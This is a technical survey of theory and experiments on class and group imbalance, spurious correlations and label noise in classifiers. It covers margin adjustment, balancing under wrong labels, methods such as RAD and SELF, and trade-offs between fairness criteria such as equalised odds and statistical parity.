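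The multipliers also have the wrong effect at the start of training. When all scores are zero, an example's gradient is proportional to its multiplier, so a minority multiplier of 0.1 cuts that group's influence to a tenth. Kini and colleagues recommend using additive terms to offset this early on and multipliers to set the final margins. On their version of the image dataset CIFAR-10 with very uneven class sizes, multipliers alone gave about 93% training accuracy after 200 passes through the data, compared with about 97% when additive terms were included. After 300 passes, the two versions had almost the same balanced accuracy.

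### Margins for imbalanced groups

When groups are imbalanced, the multipliers can change the direction of w and so reduce its reliance on the attribute. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis analyse this in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*. In their model, the core features have mean yμ_c and the spurious features have mean aμ_s, so μ_c is half the class gap and μ_s is half the attribute gap. They recommend multipliers proportional to group size, which give each group a margin inversely proportional to its size.

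The reason is simplest to see when there are far more dimensions than examples. The training examples are then nearly at right angles to each other, and every one of them ends up exactly at its target margin hᵢ. The weight vector is approximately

w ∝ Σ hᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

On average, the majority examples contribute n_maj h_maj(μ_c + μ_s) to this sum and the minority examples n_min h_min(μ_c − μ_s). The spurious parts cancel when n_maj h_maj = n_min h_min. For Waterbirds, where about 5% of the images have a mismatched background, this requires a margin ratio of 19. With equal margins, a fraction 1 − 4π0 of μ_s remains. The same factor determines how much the class means differ in background under standard training with unlimited data.

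Suppose 5% of the examples are in the minority groups, the core and spurious signals are equally strong, and ‖μ_c‖²√(n/d) = 5. The approximation above gives a worst-group error of 31% for the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, 5.7% after downsampling and 1.5% with adjusted margins. Adjusting the margins has the same effect as training on a group-balanced dataset 19% as large as the original, whereas downsampling keeps 10% of the data. The effective sample size is therefore slightly less than twice that of downsampling, as with upweighting on non-separable data.

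Behnia and colleagues prove that the worst-group error with adjusted margins is at most Φ(−c(‖μ_c‖² + ‖μ_s‖²)/√d) for some constant c, if the core signal is at least as strong as the spurious one. They also prove a lower bound for losses that use only weights and additive terms. Under severe imbalance and a strong spurious signal, the error with those losses can stay above a fixed level while the error with multipliers goes to zero.

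The proof requires d to be larger than about n² log n. For the Waterbirds training set, that is roughly 200 million dimensions, ignoring constants, while ResNet-50 features have 2,048. Behnia and colleagues think the requirement comes from their proof technique and conjecture that n log n is enough for every example to be at its target margin, but that is still about 40,000 dimensions. The theorem therefore shows that the correction can work, but it has little bearing on last-layer retraining on Waterbirds.

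The condition on signal strength may be harder to remove. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) cites a result by Wald and colleagues that, in some Gaussian models with spurious correlations, no method that fits all the training data can generalise well. Changing the margins cannot help in those cases, because the classifier still has to fit every example.

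### Margins for imbalanced classes

Class imbalance is easier to correct. Lyu and colleagues study two Gaussian classes with means ±μ and prove that, on separable data, the ratio between the classes' margins changes only the classifier's intercept. Adjusting the margins therefore has the same effect as moving the threshold after training. The best ratio gives both classes the same error.

The analysis also shows that overfitting in high dimensions differs from overfitting in one dimension. Each class's test scores follow a bell curve, but training scores that would fall below the margin are raised to it, so a large share of the training examples can sit exactly at the margin. The dimension ratio limits the average squared change in score. Raising the scores of a rare class adds little to this average, so the boundary ends up closer to the rare class. In one simulation with 10,000 examples,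 4,000 dimensions and a 15% minority, more than half of the minority examples were at the margin.

Lyu and colleagues find that the best margin ratio grows roughly as √(1/π) when the minority fraction π is small and the signal and dimension ratio are fixed. For a 1% minority, this suggests a ratio of around 10, up to a constant factor. Their exact formula approaches the larger value (1 − π)/π when there are very few examples per dimension. This agrees with Behnia and colleagues' inverse-size rule, which also applies to very high dimensions.

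They also identify when the correction is worthwhile under extreme imbalance. Let n₊ be the number of minority examples. As the dimension grows, there are three cases:

- If d/n₊ is much smaller than ‖μ‖², both errors go to zero without any correction.
- If d/n₊ is between ‖μ‖² and ‖μ‖⁴, the minority error goes to 100% with equal margins, but a suitable margin ratio brings both errors to zero.
- If d/n₊ is much larger than ‖μ‖⁴, no margin ratio does better than guessing.

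With 100 minority examples in 10,000 dimensions, for instance, d/n₊ is 100, so the middle case is roughly ‖μ‖ between 3 and 10. These limits are not sharp because they come from comparing growth rates.

Mor and Carmon consider any number of classes, with a fixed training set and a dimension that goes to infinity. Their class means are at right angles to each other, and each class has its own signal strength s. They compare margin adjustment with logit adjustment, which here means shifting each class's score by a constant after ordinary training.

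Take two classes with 10 and 100 examples and s = 0.5 for both. Their formulas give these worst-class errors when training has no intercept:

| Method | Worst-class error |
|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 31.7% |
| Downsampling to 10 and 10 | 13.2% |
| Best margin adjustment | 6.6% |
| Best logit adjustment | 0.4% |

The maximum-margin weight vector w is approximately the sum of the 10 minority examples minus the sum of the 100 majority examples. The majority sum dominates, so w separates the classes well but the threshold is badly placed. Moving the threshold after training keeps this w, which draws on all 110 examples. Margin adjustment instead gives the minority examples as much total influence as the majority examples, which makes w noisier.

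Fitting an intercept during training makes the ordinary maximum-margin classifier worse. Each training example's score includes a contribution from its own noise, which is larger for the rare class because each rare example has more influence on the classifier. The intercept balances these inflated scores, but new examples don't have this contribution. In the limit of infinite dimension, the classifier misclassifies every new example of the rare class.

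Mor and Carmon prove that logit adjustment is at least as good as margin adjustment when all the classes have equally strong signals, and their simulations mostly favour logit adjustment when larger classes also have stronger signals. But when the rare classes have the stronger signals, margin adjustment with an intercept usually does better.

They also find that with three or more classes and severe imbalance, the multiplicative part of the vector-scaling loss can have a worst-class error close to 50% even when margin adjustment has an error near zero. This part of the loss multiplies each class's score by its own constant. Margin adjustment avoids the problem by scaling all the score differences for an example by a single constant, which depends on the example's true class.

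### Which correction suits which data

The recommendations differ mainly because the papers study different kinds of imbalance and different numbers of examples per dimension.

| Analysis | Setting | Recommended correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Large models, few minority examples, a spurious feature with little noise | Downsample the groups |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Separable data with Gaussian-like tails | Downsample the classes or groups |
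| Kini and colleagues | Separable data, training far beyond zero error | Multipliers, with additive terms for early training |
| Behnia and colleagues | Imbalanced groups, d above about n² log n, core signal at least as strong as the spurious one | Multipliers proportional to group size |
| Lyu and colleagues | Two imbalanced classes, fixed dimension ratio | Margin ratio of order √(1/π) |
| Mor and Carmon | Imbalanced classes, far more dimensions than examples | Logit adjustment for equal signals; margins proportional to 1/class size, with an intercept, when rare classes have stronger signals |

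Tuning the decision threshold on held-out data is still a sensible first choice for class imbalance. Changing the threshold cannot correct a spurious correlation, so the remaining options there are downsampling or group-specific margins.

Real networks do not always follow the theory, partly because their training stops after a finite number of steps. On Waterbirds, Kini and colleagues obtained worst-group accuracy of 68.1% with standard training, 70.1% with additive terms, 75.4% with multipliers and 76.7% with both, which is the order the theory predicts. But on a version of CIFAR-10 with half of the classes cut to a hundredth of their size, additive terms alone gave 78.2% balanced accuracy and multipliers alone only 73.3%. Mor and Carmon found that their predictions held fairly well for kernel classifiers on fixed image representations, but only partly when they fine-tuned a whole network.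 They suggest that short training and changes in the representations may explain the difference.

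## What wrong class and group labels do to each intervention

Balancing needs two labels for every example, its class and its attribute, and either can be wrong. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) cite measurements in which up to 40% of human-assigned class labels for images were wrong, and they expect attribute labels to be about as unreliable. A wrong attribute label puts an example in the wrong group but leaves its training target correct. A wrong class label changes both the group and the target, which does much more damage in the Gaussian model.

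### Wrong attribute labels

Suppose each attribute label has probability p of being wrong, whatever the image looks like. In the symmetric model, each recorded minority group then has a share of

π_rec = (1 − p)π0 + p(½ − π0)

The first term is the share of real minority images, and the second is the share of majority images with a wrong attribute label. In Stromberg and colleagues' example, π0 = 1/50. With p = 10%, the two terms are 1.8% and 4.8%, so 73% of the images in each recorded minority group really belong to a majority group.

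Balancing gives each recorded group a quarter of the total weight. To find the true share of waterbirds on land, we add up those with the right attribute label and those that the labels place on water:

π_true = (1 − p)π0 / (4π_rec) + pπ0 / (4(½ − π_rec))

For p = 10%, this is 0.018/0.264 + 0.002/1.736 ≈ 0.069. The supposedly balanced data contain 6.9% of each minority group, not 25%.

Upweighting and downsampling use the attribute labels only to set the group shares, and the images and class labels are still correct. They therefore produce the same classifier as standard training on clean data with a minority share of π_true, so the earlier error formula applies. In the example, ‖Δy‖² = 20.8, ‖Δa‖² = 250 and the gaps are orthogonal, so τ = 0.723/(1 + 0.119 × 250) ≈ 0.023 and the minority error is Φ(−1.64) ≈ 5.1%, compared with 1.1% when the labels are right.

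The table repeats the calculation for other rates and adds mixup, whose formula changes in a similar way.

| Wrong attribute labels | True minority share after balancing | Worst-group error, balancing | Worst-group error, mixup with uniform λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 20.1% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 11.1% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 16.1% |
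| 50% | 2.0% | 53.6% | 53.6% |

The last row is the error of standard training, which doesn't use attribute labels. Stromberg and colleagues prove that upweighting and downsampling always have the same worst-group accuracy here, and that it falls steadily until it matches standard training at p = 1/2. Their theorem makes the same assumptions as the noise-free comparison with orthogonal gaps, except that the groups don't have to be Gaussian as long as their scores are symmetrically distributed. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, the curves for the two methods overlapped.

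Mixup performs worse because many of its pairs no longer combine two backgrounds. If a landbird on land has the attribute label "water", mixup may blend it with another landbird on land.

The theorem depends on orthogonality. In the earlier example where water hides the birds' features, full balance was worse than standard training, and the best minority share was 1/16. A few wrong attribute labels would lower the worst-group error there by making the balancing less complete.

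If the error rate is known and small, heavier weights can restore the balance. With p = 2% in the example, the usual weight on a recorded minority image is 16 times that on a recorded majority image, and raising the ratio to 47 would bring each true group's share back to 25%. No choice of group weights can make the true groups equal once p reaches 2π0, or 4% here, because at least half of each recorded minority group then comes from the majority. This limit is lower when the minority is rarer.

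### Wrong class labels

*Fairness-Enhancing Data Augmentation Methods for Worst-Group Accuracy* (Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar, 2025) extends the comparison of optimal worst-group accuracy in the Gaussian model to label noise. The squared-loss solution from earlier is enough to derive the effect of wrong class labels when the attribute labels are correct.

In standard training, if each class label has probability p of being wrong, Cov(x, y) is multiplied by 1 − 2p and Var(x) stays the same. With unlimited data, the weight vector gets shorter but keeps its direction, and if the classes are equal in size, the boundary doesn't move. With limited data, wrong labels lower accuracy because they shrink the signal without reducing the sampling noise.

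Balancing does much worse. The recorded group "waterbirds on land" now contains landbirds on land whose class label, and therefore training target, is wrong. At p = 10% they again make up 73% of the group. Because the recorded group is small, balancing gives each of these images 6.6 times the weight of a correctly labelled landbird on land. As a result, 42% of the total weight on landbirds on land goes to images labelled "waterbird".

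The classifier therefore learns to treat land as evidence for a waterbird, which is the reverse of the original correlation. In the balanced data, the recorded class is uncorrelated with the background, so Cov(x, y) points along Δy. The true class and the background are still correlated, however, and this adds a cross term to Var(x):

¼(1 − 4π_true)(ΔyΔaᵀ + ΔaΔyᵀ)

Solving the linear equations for orthogonal gaps gives

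τ = −(1 − 4π_true)‖Δy‖² / (‖Δa‖² + 4)

For mixup with uniform λ, 8 replaces 4. Because τ is negative, the majority groups are now the worst groups. In the same example, the errors are:

| Wrong class labels | Standard training, minority groups | Balancing, majority groups | Mixup, majority groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.6% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 53.6% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 53.6% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
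| 10% | 53.6% | 25.9% | 25.1% |
| 20% | 53.6% | 35.6% | 34.5% |

When 10% of class labels are wrong, balancing has a worst-group error of 25.9%, compared with 5.1% when 10% of attribute labels are wrong. With the wrong class labels, balancing still has a lower worst-group error than standard training, but its average error is 24.9% instead of 2.1%, because the high error is in the majority groups, which make up 96% of the data. The minority error is below 0.01%, so someone who checked only the minority groups would think balancing had worked very well.

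Wrong labels can also reverse the ranking. In Welfert and colleagues' synthetic data from the noise-free comparison, standard training had a worst-group error of 18.6%. Balancing has a higher worst-group error than that once about 7% of the class labels are wrong.

### Inferring the minority with a regularised model

Since wrong attribute labels are harmful, Stromberg and colleagues propose doing without them. Their method, regularized annotation of domains (RAD), has two steps:

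1. Fit a linear classifier to the representations with a very strong ℓ1 penalty, which is a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Mark every example that it misclassifies as minority.
2. Fit the last layer again on all the data, with extra weight on the marked examples and another ℓ1 penalty.

An ℓ1 penalty sets most weights to zero. If the spurious feature predicts the class well in the retraining data, the first classifier's few remaining weights should be on that feature, and it will then misclassify the images where the correlation fails. The method therefore assumes that the spurious feature is easier to use than the class features and that the class labels are correct. It also needs a held-out set with correct group labels to choose the two penalties and the extra weight.

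The main competing method is SELF, introduced in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023). In the version that Stromberg and colleagues tested, SELF uses the mistakes of the network's existing last layer to find minority examples, then fine-tunes that layer on a class-balanced selection of those examples. Stromberg and colleagues argue that it is better to train a new classifier to find the minority examples, because they can force it to rely on the spurious feature.

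The experiments used a ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a language model, for text. Retraining used half of each validation set, with up to 20% of its attribute labels flipped at random, and tuning used the other half, with no labels flipped. Besides the three image datasets described earlier, the experiments included two text datasets. In MultiNLI, negation words correlate with the two sentences in a pair contradicting each other. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the attribute is whether a comment mentions a minority identity. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten random draws of the noise.

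| Dataset | Plain retraining | Downsampling, 0% → 20% wrong | Upweighting, 0% → 20% wrong | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44.3% | 86.1% → 78.8% | 86.1% → 78.7% | 83.5% |
| MultiNLI | 65.4% | 73.2% → 65.3% | 74.3% → 65.9% | 68.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 91.8% | 95.7% → 93.2% | 95.2% → 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Waterbirds | 87.4% | 92.1% → 92.4% | 90.9% → 90.9% | 92.5% |
| CivilComments | 58.6% | 80.7% → 81.3% | 81.1% → 80.7% | 81.6% |

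Upweighting and downsampling decline together, as the theorem predicts. The Waterbirds results also fit, because the validation images are already balanced between backgrounds within each class, and flipping labels at random keeps them balanced.

On CelebA, 20% noise in the attribute labels removed about 60% of the gain from using them. Balancing the classes alone gave about 74%, and balancing the recorded groups gave 86% with clean labels but 79% with noisy ones. The noisy result is still far above the 44% of plain retraining because blond people are rare in CelebA, and balancing the recorded groups would balance the classes even if the attribute labels were completely random. The theorem assumes equal class sizes, so it leaves out this benefit, and the decline seems smaller than the theory suggests. On CivilComments, class balancing alone gave about 81.5%, and the attribute labels brought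 no further improvement, so errors in them did no harm.

RAD's advantage at low noise is smaller than Stromberg and colleagues' summary implies. They write that on several datasets it beats methods that use annotations, even with 5% noise. On CelebA with 5% noise, RAD beat upweighting (82.6%) but not downsampling (84.1%), and at 10% it led downsampling by only half a point. On Colored MNIST, it beat both only at 15% noise and above. When the attribute labels are correct, methods that use them do better than RAD on CelebA, MultiNLI and Colored MNIST.

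The strong ℓ1 penalty in the first step matters a lot on some datasets. Replacing it with a penalty on squared weights reduced worst-group accuracy from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments, but changed the results on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST by less than half a point. SELF matched RAD on CelebA in Stromberg and colleagues' runs, but reached only 60.6% on CivilComments, where toxic comments are rare. SELF reached 64.0% on MultiNLI in these runs, but the SELF paper reported 72.2%, so it is hard to say which method is better there.

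### Correcting class labels from neighbours

RAD and SELF both treat a misclassified example as a probable minority example, which goes wrong when class labels are noisy. In the Gaussian example with 10% wrong class labels, a first-step classifier that relied entirely on the background would correctly mark 3.6% of the data as minority and wrongly mark another 9.6% because of label errors. The second step would then put extra weight mainly on mislabelled examples. SELF makes this worse by keeping the examples with the highest loss.

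Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, point out that a loss designed to resist label noise doesn't solve this. A robust classifier's predictions still differ from the wrong labels, as they should, so the mislabeled examples are still marked. They instead correct the labels first, replacing each image's class label with the majority label among its k nearest images in representation space. One round is usually enough, and RAD or SELF then runs on the corrected labels.

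If all the neighbours truly belong to the same class and errors are independent, the vote is very effective. With 11 neighbours, a 20% error rate falls to 1.2% and a 30% rate to 7.8%. With 51 neighbours, the 30% rate falls to about 0.1%. Stromberg and colleagues also cite a bound on the error of nearest-neighbour classification, which includes the term

p / ((1 − 2p)√k)

This term is six times as large at p = 30% as at p = 10%, so keeping it constant requires 36 times as many neighbours. Another term in the bound grows with the square root of the dimension and normally exceeds 1 with 2,048 coordinates, so the bound guarantees nothing and is useful only as a rough guide to k.

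The larger assumption is that neighbours share a class. Stromberg and colleagues rely on it because trained networks tend to gather each class into a tight cluster. They don't recommend the same vote for attribute labels, since training a network to recognise birds doesn't train it to cluster images by background.

The assumption is least safe for minority groups. The half of CelebA's validation set used for retraining contains only about 91 blond men. If the network places some of them among dark-haired men, the vote will change their correct labels to "not blond" and remove examples that balancing needs. Even if they form their own cluster, a large k includes neighbours from other groups.

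Stromberg and colleagues tested the correction on Colored MNIST, CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments. They added random errors to the class labels of the half used for retraining and kept the half used for tuning clean. Without the correction, RAD and SELF lost a lot of worst-group accuracy. They report that adding the correction gave the best worst-group accuracy of the compared methods over a broad range of error rates. The comparison included END, an earlier method that retrains the whole network and selects examples by how uncertain its predictions are. END tolerates heavy noise but falls behind when there is little. Sankar (2025), in the talk *Understanding Last Layer Retraining Methods for Fair Classification*, described the effect of wrong class labels on uncorrected two-step methods as "catastrophic failures".

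These tests used networks trained on clean labels, so the errors affected only the last layer. Stromberg and colleagues cite evidence that representations are fairly robust to label noise, but a practitioner with unreliable labels would usually have trained the whole network on them. The errors were also random, whereas people are more likely to mislabel ambiguous images. Such images tend to resemble each other, so a mislabelled image's neighbours may well have the same wrong label.

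## Trade-offs between fairness criteria

Worst-group error depends only on the group with the highest error rate. Much of the fairness literature instead requires some rate to be equal across groups defined by a sensitive attribute, such as gender or race. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) lists demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity as the most widely used criteria.

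### Reading the criteria off the group errors

Suppose a lender predicts which applicants will repay a loan and accepts those with high enough scores. Applicants with the same attribute value form a population, which contains two groups: those who would repay (class 1) and those who would not (class 0). Let r be a population's base rate, the fraction who would repay, and let e₁ and e₀ be the error rates on its two groups. Each criterion requires one or two quantities to be the same in every population:

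- **Statistical parity** (demographic parity): the share accepted, r(1 − e₁) + (1 − r)e₀
- **Equal opportunity**: the true positive rate, 1 − e₁
- **Equalised odds**: the true positive rate 1 − e₁ and the false positive rate e₀
- **Equal accuracy**: 1 − re₁ − (1 − r)e₀
- **Predictive parity**: the share of accepted applicants who would repay, r(1 − e₁) / (r(1 − e₁) + (1 − r)e₀)

A stricter version of predictive parity also applies to rejected applicants. In the group-Gaussian model, e₁ and e₀ are values of Φ, so the group errors and base rates determine all five criteria.

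For example, let scores have mean +1 for applicants who would repay and −1 for those who would not, with standard deviation 1 in every group. Half of population A would repay, but only 20% of population B. The lender uses a threshold of 0 for A and can choose a different one for B.

| Population and threshold | Accepted | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | Accepted who would repay |
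|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0 | 50.0% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| B, 0 | 29.5% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 57.0% |
| B, −0.71 | 50.0% | 95.6% | 38.6% | 68.3% | 38.3% |
| B, 0.98 | 12.1% | 50.9% | 2.4% | 88.3% | 84.1% |
| B, 1.78 | 4.6% | 21.8% | 0.3% | 84.1% | 95.2% |

With a threshold of 0 for both populations, equal opportunity, equalised odds and equal accuracy all hold. Statistical parity requires lowering B's threshold to −0.71, which approves 38.6% of B's applicants who would not repay. Predictive parity requires raising it to 0.98, which rejects about half of those who would. Accuracy is also equal when B's threshold is 1.78, even though the lender then rejects 78% of B's applicants who would repay. This happens because most people in B would not repay, so rejecting nearly everyone in B is usually correct.

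Equal accuracy across backgrounds is just as weak a criterion in the symmetric four-group model. Each background contains one majority and one minority group, in the same proportions, so standard training always gives both backgrounds the same accuracy. In Welfert and colleagues' synthetic data, it does so even though the error on waterbirds is 0.001% on water and 18.6% on land. Balancing makes all four group errors equal, which satisfies equalised odds. But the classifier then labels about 97% of the images on water and about 3% of those on land as waterbirds, which is far from statistical parity.

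### Why the criteria conflict

Two rearrangements of the definitions explain the conflict. Writing TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates,

share accepted = FPR + r(TPR − FPR)

odds that an accepted applicant would repay = r/(1 − r) × TPR/FPR

Suppose equalised odds holds but the groups have different base rates. Their acceptance rates can then be equal only if TPR = FPR, which means that the decisions are no better than chance. The odds of repayment among accepted applicants can be equal only if the lender accepts nobody who would default, or nobody who would repay. These constraints are the core of the impossibility theorems, which show that statistical parity, equalised odds and predictive parity cannot all hold outside special cases.

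A more accurate classifier reduces only part of the conflict. With the threshold at 0, moving the class means in the example from two to four standard deviations apart would cut the gap in predictive parity from 27 points to 6. The gap in statistical parity would grow from 20 points to 29, approaching the 30-point difference in base rates.

### The Teacher-Mixture model

Different base rates are only one reason why a classifier can treat populations differently. To study several reasons together, Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, introduced the Teacher-Mixture model. It gives each population a single Gaussian and its own linear rule for assigning labels. For populations c = +1 and c = −1,

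x ~ N(cv/√d, σ_c²I), y = sign(W_c·x/√d + b_c)

The vector v separates the centres of the two populations, and W_c and b_c define the labelling rule, called the teacher. The student is a single linear classifier trained on the mixed data, without information about which population each example came from.

The classes are no longer Gaussian here, because the teacher splits each Gaussian population into two classes. But within a population, the teacher's and student's scores are jointly Gaussian, and the student misclassifies a point when their signs differ. If both boundaries pass through the population's mean, the error rate is arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. For example, a correlation of 0.9 gives an error rate of 14.4%. For other boundaries, the error rate is an integral that is easy to evaluate numerically.

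What remains is to find the student that training produces, for which Sarao Mannelli and colleagues use the replica method. They give each possible weight vector a probability proportional to exp(−loss/T), where T is a "temperature". As T falls to zero, the probability concentrates on the weights with the lowest loss. The calculation requires the average of a logarithm, log Z, over random datasets, where Z is the sum of these exponentials over all weight vectors. Averaging a logarithm is hard, but

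log Z = lim (Zᵏ − 1)/k as k → 0

and when k is a whole number, Zᵏ describes k copies, or replicas, of the student trained on the same data. Physicists compute the average for whole numbers and then continue the resulting formula down to k = 0.

That last step lacks a general proof. The result is still meant to be exact when the dimension and the number of examples grow in proportion. It reduces training to a few equations for quantities such as the student's length and its alignment with each teacher, similar to those from the convex Gaussian minimax theorem. Mathematicians have confirmed replica results for several similar convex problems. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues think those proofs would extend to their model, but they check their formulas against simulations rather than proving them.

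### Where unequal accuracy comes from

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues measure bias by dividing the accuracy on one population by the accuracy on the other, and treat a ratio below 0.8 as serious. They adapt this from the "80% rule", which compares acceptance rates. The ratio drops below 0.8 when the two teachers' labelling rules differ and one population is rare, because a single linear classifier cannot fit both rules.

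Bias can persist even when both populations have the same teacher, so that one linear rule fits everyone perfectly. This happens when the teacher is aligned with v, which gives one population mostly positive labels and the other mostly negative ones. The bias is worse when data are scarce. A likely cause is the class imbalance discussed earlier, because positive labels are rare if the mostly positive population is rare.

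Accuracy can also differ between equally represented populations if their variances differ. A tightly clustered population can have the higher accuracy even with only 10% of the data. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) explains a related effect for a shared predictor. The error in the fitted weights is the same for both populations, but each population's covariance determines how much that error raises its loss, so equal representation does not necessarily equalize the effect of estimation error.

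Despite these findings, training a separate classifier for each population is not always better than training one on both. When the smaller population had 10% of the data and the two teachers were similar, a classifier trained on both populations was more accurate on the smaller one than a classifier trained only on that population's data, unless the whole dataset was very small. At intermediate sizes, training on both also improved accuracy on the larger population. This second gain disappeared with more data, since the larger population then had enough examples of its own.

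To compare the model with real data, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues varied the proportions of two populations in CelebA. As in the theory, accuracy was higher for whichever population was more common. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because most models of imbalance would predict the same pattern.

The favoured population can also change during training. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) studied the Teacher-Mixture model with squared loss and a fresh example at every step. They proved that in high dimensions the student follows solvable differential equations. In one example, one population had 75% of the data and a variance of 0.1, and the other had a variance of 0.5. The loss first fell faster on the larger population, then on the smaller, more variable one, and ended lower on the larger one. The group favoured by neural networks trained on versions of MNIST and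 CIFAR-10 also changed during training, so a fairness measurement can depend on when training stopped.

In Sarao Mannelli and colleagues' results, a small variance helps a population, while Jain and colleagues find that a large one helps it late in training. The difference probably comes from where the populations are centred. When a population's mean lies away from its teacher's boundary, a small variance makes its labels easier to guess. If the mean is 0.5 from the boundary, for example, 84% of members have the same label when the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 60% do when it is 2. Jain and colleagues get their clearest result with both populations centred at the origin, where a small variance doesn't make the labels more predictable and only makes the inputs smaller, which reduces that population's influence on the weights.

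### Reweighting a single classifier

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues analyse two remedies, both of which require knowing each training example's population. The first, reweighting, weights each example by the product of a class weight and a population weight. For each fairness criterion, they measure unfairness as the mutual information between the outcome and the population, which is zero exactly when the criterion holds.

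The criteria reached their minima at different weights. Only one of the three class weights plotted, 0.1 on the positive class, brought several minima close together, and accuracy fell sharply on both populations there. The criteria therefore also conflict under approximate fairness, at least in this example.

Two features of the set-up limit the result. If class and attribute are correlated, multiplying a class weight by a population weight cannot give all four groups equal influence, so the comparison leaves out the group balancing analysed in earlier sections. Mutual information also depends on population sizes. In the lending example with a threshold of 0, the same gap in acceptance rates gives 0.032 bits if the populations are equally large, but only about a third as much, 0.011 bits, if B makes up 10% of the applicants.

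Margins can replace weights when the data are separable. Kini and colleagues show how accuracy and fairness change as the multipliers in their vector-scaling loss give the minority class a larger margin. With a 5% minority class, the two goals conflict little. As in Lyu and colleagues' analysis, the best margin ratio makes the two class errors equal, and moving away from equal margins can also lower the overall error.

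With a 5% minority population, there is a trade-off between overall error and equal opportunity. In the model, the class means are ±μ₁ in the minority and ±μ₂ in the majority. Both vectors have length 3 and they are at right angles, so each population needs a different direction to separate its classes. Equal margins gave the lowest overall error and the largest gap in equal opportunity. Raising the minority's margin reduced the gap to zero but increased the overall error. The margin ratio needed to close the gap grew with the dimension ratio.

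The cost is easy to calculate with unlimited data. If the weight vector is at an angle θ to μ₂, the error is Φ(−3 cos θ) on the large population and Φ(−3 sin θ) on the small one. In 10,000 decisions, this gives:

| Classifier | Error, large population | Error, small population | Mistakes, large population | Mistakes, small population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest overall error (θ ≈ 29°) | 0.44% | 7.2% | 42 | 36 |
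| Equal errors (θ = 45°) | 1.7% | 1.7% | 161 | 8 |
| A separate classifier for each | 0.13% | 0.13% | 13 | 1 |

Enforcing equal opportunity prevents 28 mistakes in the small population and causes 119 in the large one. The equal-error classifier also has the lowest worst-group error of any single linear rule, so minimising worst-group error leads to the same trade-off.

Two fairness measures can rank methods differently even on real data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 1.5 points higher with the vector-scaling loss than with group DRO, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. But the average accuracy gap between backgrounds within a class was also larger with the vector-scaling loss, at 18.1 points compared with 16.3 for group DRO.

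Mixup can also target a particular criterion. In *Data Augmentation via Subgroup Mixup for Improving Fairness*, Navarro, Little and colleagues (2023) choose which groups to blend to improve statistical parity. They tested this on ten-dimensional Gaussian groups, shifting the mean separately for class and attribute. When one population had 10 examples per class and the other had 100, blending across classes within the small population improved parity for a random forest without reducing accuracy. The base rates were equal in that test, so parity did not conflict with accuracy. A competing method, which copied examples and swapped their attribute labels, came close to parity, but its accuracy was about 50%, and a classifier that guesses at random also satisfies parity.

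### Two coupled classifiers

The last row of the table above shows how much of the trade-off comes from using one linear rule for everybody. Separate classifiers remove it, but they also give up the benefit of training on both populations. The second remedy that Sarao Mannelli and colleagues study is a compromise. They train one classifier per population and add a penalty that pulls the two weight vectors together:

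Σ_c Σ_{i in c} ℓ(W_c, b_c; xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)(‖W₊‖² + ‖W₋‖²) + (γ/2)‖W₊ − W₋‖²

When γ = 0, the classifiers are independent. As γ grows, their weight vectors converge, but each classifier keeps its own intercept and therefore its own threshold. Cross-validation sets the value of γ.

In their example, all the unfairness measures were lowest at nearly the same γ. The accuracy gap between the populations was also smallest there, and the larger population lost no accuracy. They saw a similar pattern in CelebA when they predicted wavy hair in photographs split by whether the person wore lipstick. They call these results preliminary and warn that more complex correlations in real data could make the method less effective.

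Each measure can be as low as possible at the same γ without any of them being zero, so this is consistent with the impossibility theorems, which rule out meeting all the criteria exactly. As the lending example showed, a more accurate classifier can come close to both equalised odds and predictive parity while the difference in base rates still prevents statistical parity.

The comparison with reweighting isn't quite equal, because the coupled method uses each person's population when it makes a decision and the reweighted classifier does not. Some of the coupled method's advantage may come from having two thresholds, which a reweighted classifier could also have. Using someone's gender or race in this way may be unlawful in lending or hiring, even if it improves the measures.

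### Moving the distributions themselves

A third approach leaves the classifier alone and changes the data. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, call a distribution ideal if the best possible classifier on it is exactly fair, whatever the relative costs of the two kinds of error. The classifier may use the attribute. For one-dimensional Gaussian groups, they prove that a distribution is ideal for equal opportunity if and only if the two populations have

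- the same gap between class means, measured in standard deviations
- the same ratio between the standard deviations of the two classes
- the same base rate

One population is then a shifted and rescaled copy of the other, so the best classifier makes the same errors on both. If the base rates are also equal, all five criteria hold at once. This is one of the special cases that the impossibility theorems allow.

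Sharma and colleagues look for the ideal distribution closest to the original in KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Their case study compares leaving the data unchanged, changing only the disadvantaged population, changing all four groups, and matching the populations' means. When the original distribution had a large gap in statistical parity, changing all four groups achieved perfect fairness and stayed close to the original. Matching means or changing only the disadvantaged population moved the data much further from the original. These interventions assume equal base rates, so a reweighting step must first address any difference.

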